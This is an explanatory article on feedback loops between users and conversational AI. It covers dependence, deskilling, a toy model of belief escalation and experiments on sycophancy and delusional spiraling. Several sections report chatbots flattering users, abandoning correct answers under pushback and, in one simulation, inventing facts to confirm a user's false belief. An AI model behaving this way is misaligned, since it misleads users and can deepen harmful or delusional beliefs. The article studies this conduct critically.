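# Feedback loops between users and conversational AI and their long-term effects on user independence

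## Chatbots, reliance and independence

A chatbot is a conversational AI system built on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting one small piece at a time. Some chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are general assistants. Others, such as Replika and Character.AI, are companion products designed to stand in for human company. Both kinds create a feedback loop, in which what the user writes affects the chatbot's next reply and that reply affects what the user writes next.

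Most of the time, the feedback loop has no notable effect. For example, someone asks for a recipe, finds it has too much garlic, and asks for another. Researchers took an interest because the same back-and-forth, over a very long conversation or months of daily use, might strengthen a mistaken belief, deepen an attachment to the chatbot, or lead the user to rely on it for more and more. Another question is whether people who use chatbots for years lose abilities or never develop ones they otherwise would have.

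### How a chatbot produces a reply

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function that takes in a string of words and returns a probability for every possible next word. (Strictly, it works with tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.) Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over many words after "My favourite food is". The software picks one token in line with these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the reply is complete. Because the picking involves chance, the same question can produce different replies.

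On every turn, the software gives the model the entire conversation so far and a system prompt, as Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues explain in *Technological folie à deux* (2025). The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company writes and the user does not normally see. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed during the conversation, so only the text carries over from one turn to the next.

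A chatbot's input includes the earlier messages in the conversation, both the user's and its own. If a woman mentions in her first message that she is a vegetarian and asks twenty messages later what to cook, the suggestions will probably leave out meat. Conversation would be impossible if every message had to stand alone. But the input doesn't separate true statements from false ones, so if her first message had contained a mistaken idea about her landlord, that mistake would be part of the input for every later reply.

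Many products also store information between conversations, which may include facts about the user or documents the user uploaded. The software searches this information and adds what it finds to the model's input. Engineers call one common version of this retrieval-augmented generation. As a result, a remark the user made in March can affect a reply in a new conversation in June.

All of this happens after training, which has two stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model is still a rather poor assistant, so in post-training they adjust the weights further to make it produce replies people would consider good. They may train it on example conversations or reward answers that a program can check. They also have people score sample replies, then train the model to produce the kinds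 of reply that scored well more often.

Developers want replies that are accurate and good for the user, but they use ratings as a substitute because those qualities are harder to measure. Dohnány and colleagues call the gap between what developers want and what users rate highly a "proxy failure". People often like hearing that they are right, so ratings can push a model towards agreeing with them.

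Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate the user in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the user's interests. Suppose a man pastes in the speech he has written for his sister's wedding and asks whether it is funny. It runs twenty minutes, and the longest joke is about her former fiancé. A sycophantic reply calls it hilarious and heartfelt. A more useful one suggests cutting it to five minutes and leaving out the former fiancé. If the speech were good, the same praise would be accurate and therefore not sycophantic. Dohnány and colleagues define the word more loosely, as a tendency to agree with users' expressed views and validate them, which also covers much harmless agreement.

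### When reliance becomes dependence

Reliance means using a chatbot for a task or a need, whether or not the user could manage without it. A man who asks a chatbot for an opinion on his speech is relying on it, even if he could have asked a friend. Dependence is reliance that the user cannot easily reduce, because their ability, confidence or alternatives have weakened.

An office worker who has a chatbot draft all her routine emails relies on it, but she is not dependent on it if she can write them herself when the service is down, a little more slowly and without concern. If she instead puts the emails off until the afternoon because she no longer trusts her own wording, she has become dependent, even though she may use the chatbot no more than before. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of dependence. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask patients whether they feel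 they could live without the chatbot and whether they have felt distressed when they could not reach it. The answers give a better indication of dependence.

A user can meet the definition of dependence even if the chatbot didn't cause it. Someone may turn to a chatbot because they already have few friends, in which case heavy use is a sign of isolation and may not have contributed to it. Much of the difficulty in studying dependence is telling these cases apart. One way is to take the chatbot away from some users at random and measure what changes, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day and who would accept $40 a week to go without AI. Everyone in the sample relied on a chatbot, but the most dependent users may well have turned the offer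 down.

Independence is the ability to manage without the chatbot, and it has three parts, which need not rise and fall together.

One part of independence is judgement, which means weighing a claim and reaching a view of one's own, and includes noticing when a fluent reply is wrong. Another is having other people to turn to, whether for company or for help with a spreadsheet. These two kinds of help overlap, because even a purely practical use of AI can take the place of a conversation with somebody. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, some of the people who gave up AI for two weeks were asked how their social lives had changed. In 7.7% of the answers, they described going to friends, relatives or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot.

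The remaining part of independence is the ability to do tasks unaided. Researchers measure it by unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task when AI is unavailable. This ability is separate from social connection, since a programmer may do very well on such a test and still have nobody to talk to. People can also keep this ability while using help regularly. For example, someone who uses a calculator every day but can still tell when a restaurant bill is badly wrong has kept the skill needed to check the bill.

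### Skills lost and skills never learned

People can perform poorly without AI for two reasons. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a bookkeeper who reconciled accounts by hand for ten years hands the job to an AI system and three years later can no longer trace an error through the ledger herself. An unformed skill is one that a person never acquires because AI did the work that would have taught it. A student who has a chatbot write every essay from the first term may graduate without having learned to build an argument.

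A researcher can detect deskilling in the bookkeeper by comparing her current results with her earlier ones, if records exist. The student never formed the skill, so the researcher has to compare the student with others who wrote their own essays, and those students may differ in other ways, such as how much they cared about the course. An unformed skill is also harder to notice in oneself, because the student has no memory of being better at the task, whereas the bookkeeper may remember being quicker.

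Whether either outcome is harmful depends on whether the person will ever need the skill. People have lost many abilities without much regret once machines took over the work. Lacking the skill becomes a problem when the machine fails or someone has to check its output.

### Where the concern came from

People worried about losing skills to automation long before chatbots. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with automated industrial plants. She observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the human operator to watch over the system and take control when something goes wrong. But manual skill deteriorates without use, so an operator who has spent months watching will be clumsier at the controls than one who ran the plant by hand. The operator also has to take over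 when conditions are abnormal and the job calls for more skill than usual.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the people running automated plants in her day had learned the work manually, and that later operators could not be expected to have that background. In today's terms, the older operators faced deskilling, while the younger ones faced unformed skill. She also concluded that the most reliable systems, where people rarely need to step in, may require the most spending on training.

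How far this applies to chatbots is an open question. Her operators were trained staff with a defined duty to take over, and a plant in trouble usually sets off an alarm. Someone drafting a letter with a chatbot has no such duty and gets no alarm, because the chatbot words wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Checking is therefore harder than in a control room, though a mistake in a letter usually does far less harm.

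Concern about belief arose separately and more recently. During 2025, accounts appeared in newspapers and online forums of users whose beliefs had escalated during long conversations with chatbots, in some cases into what looked like delusion. Two of the psychiatrists among Dohnány's co-authors had seen similar patterns in their UK clinics, in people with emerging psychosis or mania. The group used the old psychiatric term *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other, to describe what they thought might be happening, but warned that such anecdotal reports make it hard to establish causes. Regulators still reacted quickly. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, The Nightly reported in *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

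### How many people use chatbots, and for what

The best usage figures are for ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues counted 700 million weekly users in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, who sent 18 billion messages a week. Weekly users had reached 900 million by late February 2026, according to CTV News, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for that September. The true number of people is probably somewhat lower, though no reliable public estimate exists. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in the 2025 study explaining that OpenAI counts logins and browser cookies, so a person with two accounts can be counted twice.

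Most ChatGPT use is practical. Chatterji and colleagues used an automated system to classify about 1.1 million messages from 2024 and 2025, without any person reading them, and nearly 80% fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. About one message in ten asked for tutoring or teaching, and these requests most directly raise the question of how chatbots affect skills that users have not yet formed. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise work on text that the user had supplied, though not necessarily written.

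The mix of ChatGPT requests has since shifted. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data from October 2026 in which practical advice is the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and coding help makes up only 4.6%. About one message in five now seeks information, roughly level with writing (Southern, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026). Work makes up 32.2% of requests (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). However, these figures cover consumer accounts and exclude the AI use that employers pay for, where much of any deskilling at work would happen.

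Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, volunteered by a panel of Americans and collected independently of OpenAI. Health is the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten. Questions about schoolwork rise in late August and fall by half over the winter break.

Personal matters take up a small share of chatbot use. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and role play at 0.4%. Among Zhao and colleagues' participants, relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of conversations. Some other estimates are higher. Studies cited by Dohnány and colleagues put the prevalence of chatbot use for companionship, emotional support or personal advice at 2% to 24%, and a 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders placed therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative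 AI. Chatterji and colleagues consider that ranking unrepresentative, probably rightly, because it was based on a hand-picked collection of forum posts and articles.

Even so, 1.9% of 18 billion is about 340 million messages a week. A few very heavy users could account for much of that total, so the share of users may differ from the share of messages. The 2025 sample also left out users who gave their age as under 18, as well as all conversations on Replika, Character.AI and other products people use specifically for company.

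## How a two-way loop differs from one-way amplification

A chatbot can strengthen a belief without any feedback loop. Suppose a man suspects that his neighbour is moving the garden fence a few centimetres at a time. If a chatbot supports any suspicion, however sure the user sounds, talking to it may make him more suspicious. This is one-way amplification, in which one side strengthens a tendency in the other without being changed in return. The user can also be the one who amplifies. If the man made up his mind about the fence years ago, his messages may make the chatbot agree with him more and more without its agreement changing what he thinks.

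In a feedback loop, a user's suspicion makes the chatbot more supportive, and its support makes the user more suspicious. Engineers call a loop closed when the connection forms a cycle and open when something breaks that cycle, according to the *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the companion site to a control engineering textbook.

One-way influence can only take a belief so far, whereas a loop can keep raising it after the original cause has gone.

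### A small model

A model with two quantities makes the difference exact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let u be the user's conviction and c the chatbot's endorsement of the belief, with zero as neutral for both. Each turn of the conversation produces new values from the old ones:

next u = a·u + b·c

next c = h·u + d·c

The number a is the share of the user's conviction that carries over from one turn to the next when the chatbot is neutral. The number d is the equivalent for the chatbot and represents self-consistency, a chatbot's tendency to continue in line with its own earlier messages. Both numbers are below 1, so either side drifts back to neutral without influence from the other. The number b is the chatbot's influence on the user, and h represents mirroring, in which the user's messages shift the chatbot's later messages towards the same content.

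Take a = 0.8, d = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and start with h = 0, so that the chatbot affects the user but the user has no effect on the chatbot. One day the man finds a fresh scratch on a fence post, and his conviction jumps by 1. The jump fades by a fifth each turn, and after ten turns only 0.11 of it remains. If his brother-in-law instead brings up the fence every day and adds the same amount each turn, conviction rises until the fifth lost each turn equals the amount added. It then settles at five times that amount.

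One-way influence can still be large. Suppose instead that the steady push acts on the chatbot, perhaps because its system prompt includes an instruction to take customers' worries seriously. Even without a loop, a push of 1 makes the chatbot's endorsement settle at 2 and the user's conviction at 3, three times the original push.

If b is zero and h is not, the chatbot's endorsement follows the man's conviction up and down but has no effect on it.

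### When a loop escalates

With h = 0.2, both links are present. A lasting rise of 1 in the user's conviction eventually raises the chatbot's endorsement by h/(1−d), which is 0.4. That endorsement raises conviction by a further 0.4 × b/(1−a), or 0.6. Further trips round the loop add 0.36, then 0.216, and so on, for a total rise of 2.5, including the original 1. The brother-in-law's steady push therefore eventually raises conviction by 12.5 times its own size, instead of five times. The jump after the scratch still fades, but more slowly, with 0.40 of it left after ten turns.

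At h = 0.5, one trip round the loop returns 1.5 units for every unit that goes in. After a single jump, conviction dips from 1 to 0.79 while the chatbot's endorsement builds up. Conviction passes 1 again on the seventh turn and then doubles about every eleven turns, even without further scratches or the brother-in-law. Real conviction can't grow for ever, because the man reaches complete certainty or goes to bed, or the chatbot is already agreeing as strongly as it can. The equations leave out these limits, so they can show that a belief will escalate but not where it will stop.

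In general, escalation occurs when b·h is greater than (1−a)(1−d). The left side is the product of the two links' strengths, and the right side is the product of the rates at which each party drifts back to neutral. With these numbers, the right side is 0.1, so escalation occurs when h is above one third. Because the links multiply, a strong one can make up for a weak one, but cutting either to zero prevents escalation.

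A larger d lowers the threshold for escalation. If h stays at 0.2, where the loop settled, and d rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the right-hand side falls to 0.04 while b·h stays at 0.06. The loop then escalates, even though the chatbot is no quicker to agree with any given message than before. A developer who checks only how a chatbot answers a single opening message would therefore miss part of the risk.

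*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explains how the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson reached the same kind of condition for arms races. In his equations, each nation arms in response to the other and cuts back because of the expense. The race escalates without limit when the product of the two reactions exceeds the product of the two restraints. Richardson found that the model closely fit the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The equations also allow an arms race between two nations with no grievance against each other, if each reacts strongly enough to the other's weapons. Similarly, a belief can escalate between a user and a chatbot even if the user began with a passing doubt and nobody designed the chatbot to mislead.

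### Loops that correct

Feedback can also hold things steady. A thermostat keeps a room near the chosen temperature by turning the heating down as the room warms up. The equivalent in the model is a negative h, which means the chatbot disagrees more firmly as the user becomes more convinced. At h = −0.2, the effect of a steady push settles at 3.1 times the size of the push, compared with five times if the chatbot did not adjust to the user.

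| Values (a = 0.8, b = 0.3) | Returned by one trip round the loop | Where a steady push of 1 on the user settles |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0, d = 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| h = 0.2, d = 0.5 | 0.6 | 12.5 |
| h = 0.5, d = 0.5 | 1.5 | never settles |
| h = 0.2, d = 0.8 | 1.5 | never settles |
| h = −0.2, d = 0.5 | −0.6 | 3.1 |

Correction only works if the user moves towards what the chatbot writes. Some people become more convinced when contradicted, which makes b negative as well. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so conviction and disagreement can then increase each other. Very strong correction can also backfire because, according to FBSwiki, feedback can make a system unstable. In the model, an h below −2 makes conviction swing from one side of neutral to the other, further each time.

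### How researchers tell the two apart

Rising conviction alone does not show that a loop exists. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes the same difficulty with arms races. Two countries' military spending may grow exponentially because each has a powerful arms industry at home, or because both are responding to a third country. A user's false belief may likewise grow because of an illness, or because of a forum he reads between conversations. In the model, conviction would climb even without a chatbot if *a* were above 1.

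The most direct test for a two-way loop is to remove the user's influence on the chatbot and compare the results. Researchers give some people a chatbot that responds to their views and give others something that doesn't, such as a fixed text or a chatbot that makes errors at random, regardless of the user's beliefs. If the results are the same for both groups, the users' effect on the chatbot added nothing. In work on skills, the equivalent is to fix the share of tasks a person hands to AI, which would otherwise rise as their skill falls. The comparison is fair only if the two versions are otherwise alike. A page of text differs from a chatbot in many ways besides not responding to the reader, and a chatbot that didn't respond to anything its user said would soon seem broken.

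Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that it would be unethical to draw people into delusions to see whether a chatbot deepens them. They instead use existing chat logs, fitting a statistical model with and without the chatbot's influence on the user.

Comparisons of this kind rest on an idea that the economist Clive Granger published in 1969. One series of measurements "Granger-causes" another if its past helps predict the other's future, beyond what the other's own past already predicts. To apply this to the man and his fence, a researcher would first forecast his conviction at each turn from his conviction at earlier turns, and measure the errors. She would then add the chatbot's earlier endorsements to the forecast. If the errors shrink by more than chance would explain, endorsement Granger-causes conviction. She would then repeat the test in the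 other direction. In the small model, this means estimating b and h and checking whether either could be zero. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) gives the full definition, which also requires the improvement to remain when the forecast includes every other available series.

A loop would produce a result in both directions, but so could other things. The test shows whether one series helps to predict another, not what would happen if somebody changed the chatbot. One series may falsely appear to cause another when a third influences both with a delay, according to *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019). Suppose the man has slept badly and his messages become more excitable. The chatbot matches his tone at once with a dramatic reply about the neighbour, and five minutes later he announces a new suspicion that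 he would have reached anyway. The reply helps to predict the suspicion but didn't cause it.

A researcher with only weekly averages would see conviction and endorsement rise in the same week and couldn't tell which rose first. The usual version of the Granger causality test also assumes that effects are proportional to their causes, although the underlying definition doesn't require this (*Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles*, 2025).

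A subtler problem arises when one series carries a record of the other. In an example from Butler and colleagues, a series X influences a series Y, but Y does not influence X. Two successive values of Y are enough to work out X, so Y looks useful for predicting X and the test wrongly indicates influence in both directions. A forecast that used the exact rule for X would avoid the mistake, because X's own past would predict it perfectly, but researchers rarely know the exact rule. Chatbots often produce such records because they restate what users tell them. If the man types only "again last night" and the chatbot replies that he now seems certain about the fence, the reply may be a better measure of his conviction than his own message. The reply would then improve the forecast even if he never read it.

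Granger tests are therefore stronger evidence than a simple correlation but weaker than an experiment. The two experiments below each measured influence in both directions.

### Bias passed from people to AI and back to people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether AI trained on slightly biased human judgements would pass a larger bias back to people. Fifty participants saw each set of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier, a much simpler kind of AI than a chatbot, on these 5,000 judgements. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

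The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt, but when they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it labelled every set of faces "sad". When the faces don't help predict the label, a classifier does best by always giving the more common answer.

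Another fifty people then did the task. Working alone at first, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. On each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change their own. The share of "more sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's, gradually rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, so they had picked up the bias themselves and weren't just copying. When people took the classifier's place in the middle of the chain, the bias didn't grow, and the final group's answers barely changed. But when the researchers told participants that these human answers came from AI, "more sad" responses rose from 49.0% to 54.6%, so part of the effect comes from what people believe about AI.

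In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their average bias from 0.6 points to 2.7, while working with an accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

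Glickman and Sharot describe their result as a feedback loop, but their experiment didn't complete one. The classifier learned from one group and influenced a second. It didn't respond to the second group's answers during the task, and nobody retrained it on those answers afterward. The study is therefore good evidence for each link in the loop separately, but the influence on the second group was one-way amplification.

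The bias might have escalated if the experiment had closed the loop by retraining the classifier on the second group's answers. The classifier's training data had a bias of about 3 points, and the second group showed an average bias of about 6. But people working alone tended to lose their bias with practice (the first group went from 57% "more sad" in the first block to 52% afterwards), and a retrained classifier might not exaggerate by the same factor. For chatbots, the equivalent loop would run across model versions, with developers training each new model partly on text and ratings from people who had used earlier ones.

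### Debates in which the chatbot changed its position

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues ran an experiment that was closer to ordinary chatbot use, because the chatbot could respond to the person it was talking to. They recruited 266 American adults and assigned each one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. A third read a fixed statement against their own view. The rest debated for at least ten minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against them. For half of these debaters, the system prompt also contained personal details, including their age, occupation and the argument they had already written on the topic.

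The debates hardly changed people's opinions. On a five-point scale, those who debated the standard chatbot changed their opinion by 0.12 points more than those who read the statement, and those who debated the personalised one by 0.18 points more. Either difference could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's position shifted considerably, by 1.20 points in the standard version and 1.46 in the personalised one, on average towards neutral and so towards the user. The gap between person and chatbot roughly halved, but participants perceived much less narrowing than had occurred.

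The results suggest that h is large and b is close to zero, which would make the influence one-way, from user to chatbot. However, the estimate of h may be too high, because the chatbot began from a position the researchers had assigned to it and might have drifted back towards the middle in any long conversation, whatever the user wrote. Comparison with the fixed statement cannot rule this out, since a fixed statement cannot drift. The effect of personalisation is also uncertain, because the two versions of the chatbot differed by only about a quarter of a point, which is small compared with the variation between conversations.

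The evidence that b is zero is even weaker. The uncertainty around the 0.12 figure ranges from about −0.2 to almost 0.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Jiang and colleagues also measured the size of each change but not its direction, so somebody who moved away from the chatbot's position counted the same as somebody it persuaded. Results also varied a lot between debates. In 36 of the 166, the gap closed mainly because the person moved, although readers of the fixed statement also changed their opinions by 0.75 points on average.

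If there was a loop in these debates, it was settling. Both sides changed position less often as the conversation went on, and rarely after about twenty turns. But the chatbot started out as an opponent, whereas the worrying cases involve a chatbot that agrees with the user from early on, so the experiment shows little about the value of b in those conversations.

Ten minutes may also be too short to detect a link that matters over months. In the small model, suppose the user's conviction fades by only 2% a turn and the chatbot's endorsement by 10%. With h = 0.25, a b of 0.01 is enough for escalation. Conviction would take about 170 turns to double, so an experiment with a few dozen turns would almost certainly record no change.

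## How agreement and conviction build on each other in a conversation

Suppose a woman's team goes to lunch without inviting her. That evening she asks a chatbot whether they are trying to exclude her, and adds that she may be overthinking it. The chatbot replies that her feelings are valid and that being left out like this can point to a deeper problem in a team. She is now slightly surer that they are trying to exclude her. Her next message doesn't mention overthinking, but adds that a colleague was curt with her on Monday.

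The chatbot's next reply depends on the whole conversation, which now contains two complaints and the chatbot's own comment about a deeper problem. The chatbot tends to mirror the user and to stay consistent with what it has already said. Both tendencies make it more likely to treat the lunch and the Monday incident as a pattern, and the user goes into work the next day looking for that pattern.

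This can happen without anyone lying. The woman has information about her office that the chatbot lacks, so her account is evidence that a good reply should consider. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes sycophancy about facts as an excessive response to such evidence, in which the model moves towards the user's belief by more than the user's word justifies. On that view, the fault is one of degree and is awkward to fix, because training a chatbot to disregard what users believe would also stop it from using the things they are right about. How to prevent the excessive response while keeping the justified one remains an open problem.

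A more insistent user doesn't always get more agreement. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measured how often models accepted false medical claims. In exchanges of several turns, models accepted the claims 8.7% of the time when the user offered no evidence and 5.7% when the user cited several fake sources. With a single message, fake sources had the opposite effect, raising the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%. Perhaps a specific false source gives the model something to reject once the conversation is under way.

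### How the two sides' biases fit together

Dohnány and colleagues (*Nature Mental Health*, 2026) argue that neither the chatbot's faults nor the user's can explain the cycle alone. Their framework, bidirectional belief amplification, pairs tendencies of chatbots with biases that psychologists have long documented in people.

A chatbot's sycophancy can reinforce confirmation bias, the tendency to give extra weight to information that fits what one already believes. If a woman thinks her team is excluding her, she will probably remember an agreeable reply better than a sceptical one, and the chatbot mostly agrees with her. Sycophancy can also reinforce motivated reasoning, in which people follow the line of thought that makes them feel better. If she blames the team, for example, she doesn't have to wonder whether she was rude to them last week.

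Chatbots also adapt their manner to the conversation, which Dohnány and colleagues call role play. If a user writes like a detective, the chatbot gradually starts to write like one too. People prefer the company of those who resemble them, a tendency known as homophily, so this adaptation makes them more likely to keep talking to the chatbot.

A confident tone is usually some guide to how much a person knows. It is a poorer guide with a chatbot, so a user who gives it the same weight will adjust their beliefs too much. Chatbots also tend to overcorrect, abandoning a sound answer too readily when the user objects. A chatbot that is sceptical in its first reply may therefore drop that scepticism after the woman's second message.

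Finally, developers build human-like features into chatbots, and people readily attribute feelings and intentions to things that have none. Dohnány and colleagues suspect that users who see a chatbot as a friend will question it less, but there is little direct evidence for this. In one study they cite, users' beliefs shifted more when they thought the chatbot was intelligent, and this predicted the shift better than whether they thought it was conscious.

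The framework also implies that people with psychosis are at greater risk. They tend to reach confident conclusions from very little evidence, so each validating reply may strengthen their conviction more than it would other people's. But the framework's authors acknowledge that most of it is a hypothesis, and they don't know how common the process is.

### Three hundred simulated conversations

Dohnány and colleagues tested whether the cycle could occur by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play the user and another play the chatbot. Every conversation opened with the missed lunch and ran for ten turns. They gave the simulated users different degrees of paranoia and the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran each pairing ten times, for 300 conversations in all. Another copy of the model then rated the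 paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

A one-unit rise in the user's paranoia rating predicted a rise of 0.450 in the rating of the chatbot's next message, and a one-unit rise in the chatbot's rating predicted a rise of 0.374 in the user's. These figures control for each side's tendency to carry on as before and for differences between pairings. Both links of the feedback loop were therefore present, although the two coefficients alone don't show whether the loop would escalate.

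However, both parties were simulated, which weakens the result considerably. The researchers instructed one copy to be paranoid and, in some conversations, told the other to encourage it. The results are therefore better evidence about how a chatbot adapts to a paranoid user than about how a person responds to the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues express the same reservation.

Comparisons with real people suggest that the user's side of a conversation is harder to simulate than the model's. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while human users were less sycophantic than the models. In conversations with humans, sycophancy on each side increased it on the other, but when simulated users became more sycophantic, the model then became less so. A simulation can therefore get even the direction of a feedback effect wrong.

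The chatbot's side of the feedback loop seems easier to measure than the user's. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, used three different language models to play the user and found that each chatbot's rate of sycophancy hardly changed between them. Mehta and colleagues studied chat logs from real users and found that a model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs better than one in which influence runs only one way.

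### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

A language model told to act paranoid may exaggerate human weaknesses. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) instead simulated a user with no such weaknesses, an ideal Bayesian who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She is trying to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous. In every simulation, the vaccine is safe.

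The conversation proceeds in rounds, each with four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she voices that view in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question, which might be two of the day's headlines.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever report will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it is impartial, and truthfully reports one of its two facts at random.
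4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial. The next round then begins.

A chatbot that agrees with whatever a user said last will support her false belief that a vaccine is dangerous without trying to persuade her of it. It would agree just as readily if she said the vaccine was safe.

The user starts out 50% sure that the vaccine is dangerous. A fact that points towards danger turns up with probability 2/5 if the vaccine is safe and 3/5 if it is dangerous, so each fact is weak evidence. Each conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues varied π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations at each value. They called a delusional spiral catastrophic if the user became at least 99% sure of the false belief at any point. They chose these values somewhat arbitrarily, but report that other choices change the overall rates but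 not the pattern.

### Working through an example

Suppose a user begins by mentioning doubts about the flu vaccine. The chatbot can cite a study that found no link between the vaccine and a serious illness, or a report of one severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot would be equally likely to mention either, but a sycophantic one would mention the allergic reaction or invent a study that did find a link.

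Either report is evidence of danger, because such a fact is 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, from 1:1 to 1.5:1, and her confidence rises from 50% to 60%. A second such fact raises it to 69% and a third to 77%. After twelve, the odds are about 130:1 and her confidence is above 99%. Only the net number matters, so twenty facts for danger and eight against would have the same effect.

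As the user grows more confident in the false belief, she voices it more often, which also changes what she hears next. Suppose the chatbot is sycophantic in every round but may report only true facts. When she voices the false belief, it can support her unless both its facts favour the truth, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). It therefore supports the false belief in 64% of those rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. When she voices the true belief, it supports the false one in only 16% of rounds, because both facts would have to favour the false belief.

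The table combines these cases to show the chance that the next fact she hears will favour the false belief, for chatbots that follow their strategy in every round.

| User's confidence in the false belief | Impartial | Random errors | Sycophantic, true facts only | Sycophantic, free to invent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 77% | 40% | 50% | 53% | 77% |
| 99% | 40% | 50% | 64% | 99% |

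At the start, the sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts is no more misleading on average than the impartial one. It becomes more misleading only after a few facts have, by chance, moved the user toward the false belief. Once the user is more than about 71% confident in that belief, the next fact is more likely to support it than to oppose it.

### How often the user spirals

Catastrophic spirals are very rare with an impartial chatbot. Under the model's rules, their rate can't exceed about 0.8% however long the conversation lasts, because a spiral requires twelve more facts pointing in the wrong direction than in the right one, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

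Chandra and colleagues found that the rate rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, where the chatbot's reports depend only on the user's opinion, half of users became 99% sure of the falsehood and the other half became sure of the truth, for equally bad reasons. The first opinion a user voices strongly affects which belief they end up with, though a calculation from the model's rules suggests that about a quarter of users still end up on the opposite side.

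At low values of π, the loop mostly prolongs the effect of misleading facts that come up by chance. When π is 0.1, even a completely convinced user hears a fact favouring the false belief only 46% of the time, so the evidence still tends to move her back toward the truth. When π is 0.6, the evidence tends to strengthen the false belief once she is about 57% sure of it, and a single misleading fact at the start is enough to make her that sure.

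No single value of π describes a chatbot, because the rate of sycophancy evidently depends on the subject and on what researchers count. Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a rough range, from tests of leading models that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. But those tests counted any change towards the user's view, and the models changed from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, according to a summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026). The three newer models in *FIGS* gave sycophantic replies in roughly 38% to 72% of scenarios, while the medical study found rates below 10%.

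### A chatbot that errs at random

To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of false information, Chandra and colleagues used a random-error control like the one described in the previous section. The control chatbot makes random claims at the same rate π, whatever the user has said, so it still influences the user but does not mirror them.

Random errors also caused some spirals, but fewer than sycophancy did at every value of π above zero. Under the model's rules, if all the chatbot's claims are random, about 23% of users will reach 99% confidence in the false belief at some point in 100 rounds, compared with about 50% under full sycophancy. This happens because random claims will sometimes support the false belief many times in a row, and the user treats them as evidence.

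If random claims have made a user 99% sure of something, the next claim is as likely to oppose her belief as to support it, so she may well drift back. The sycophantic chatbot's claims depend on her opinion, so once she is 99% sure, its next claim is 99% likely to support her belief. Making the chatbot's replies independent of her opinion removes both this protection of an established belief and the early push towards either extreme.

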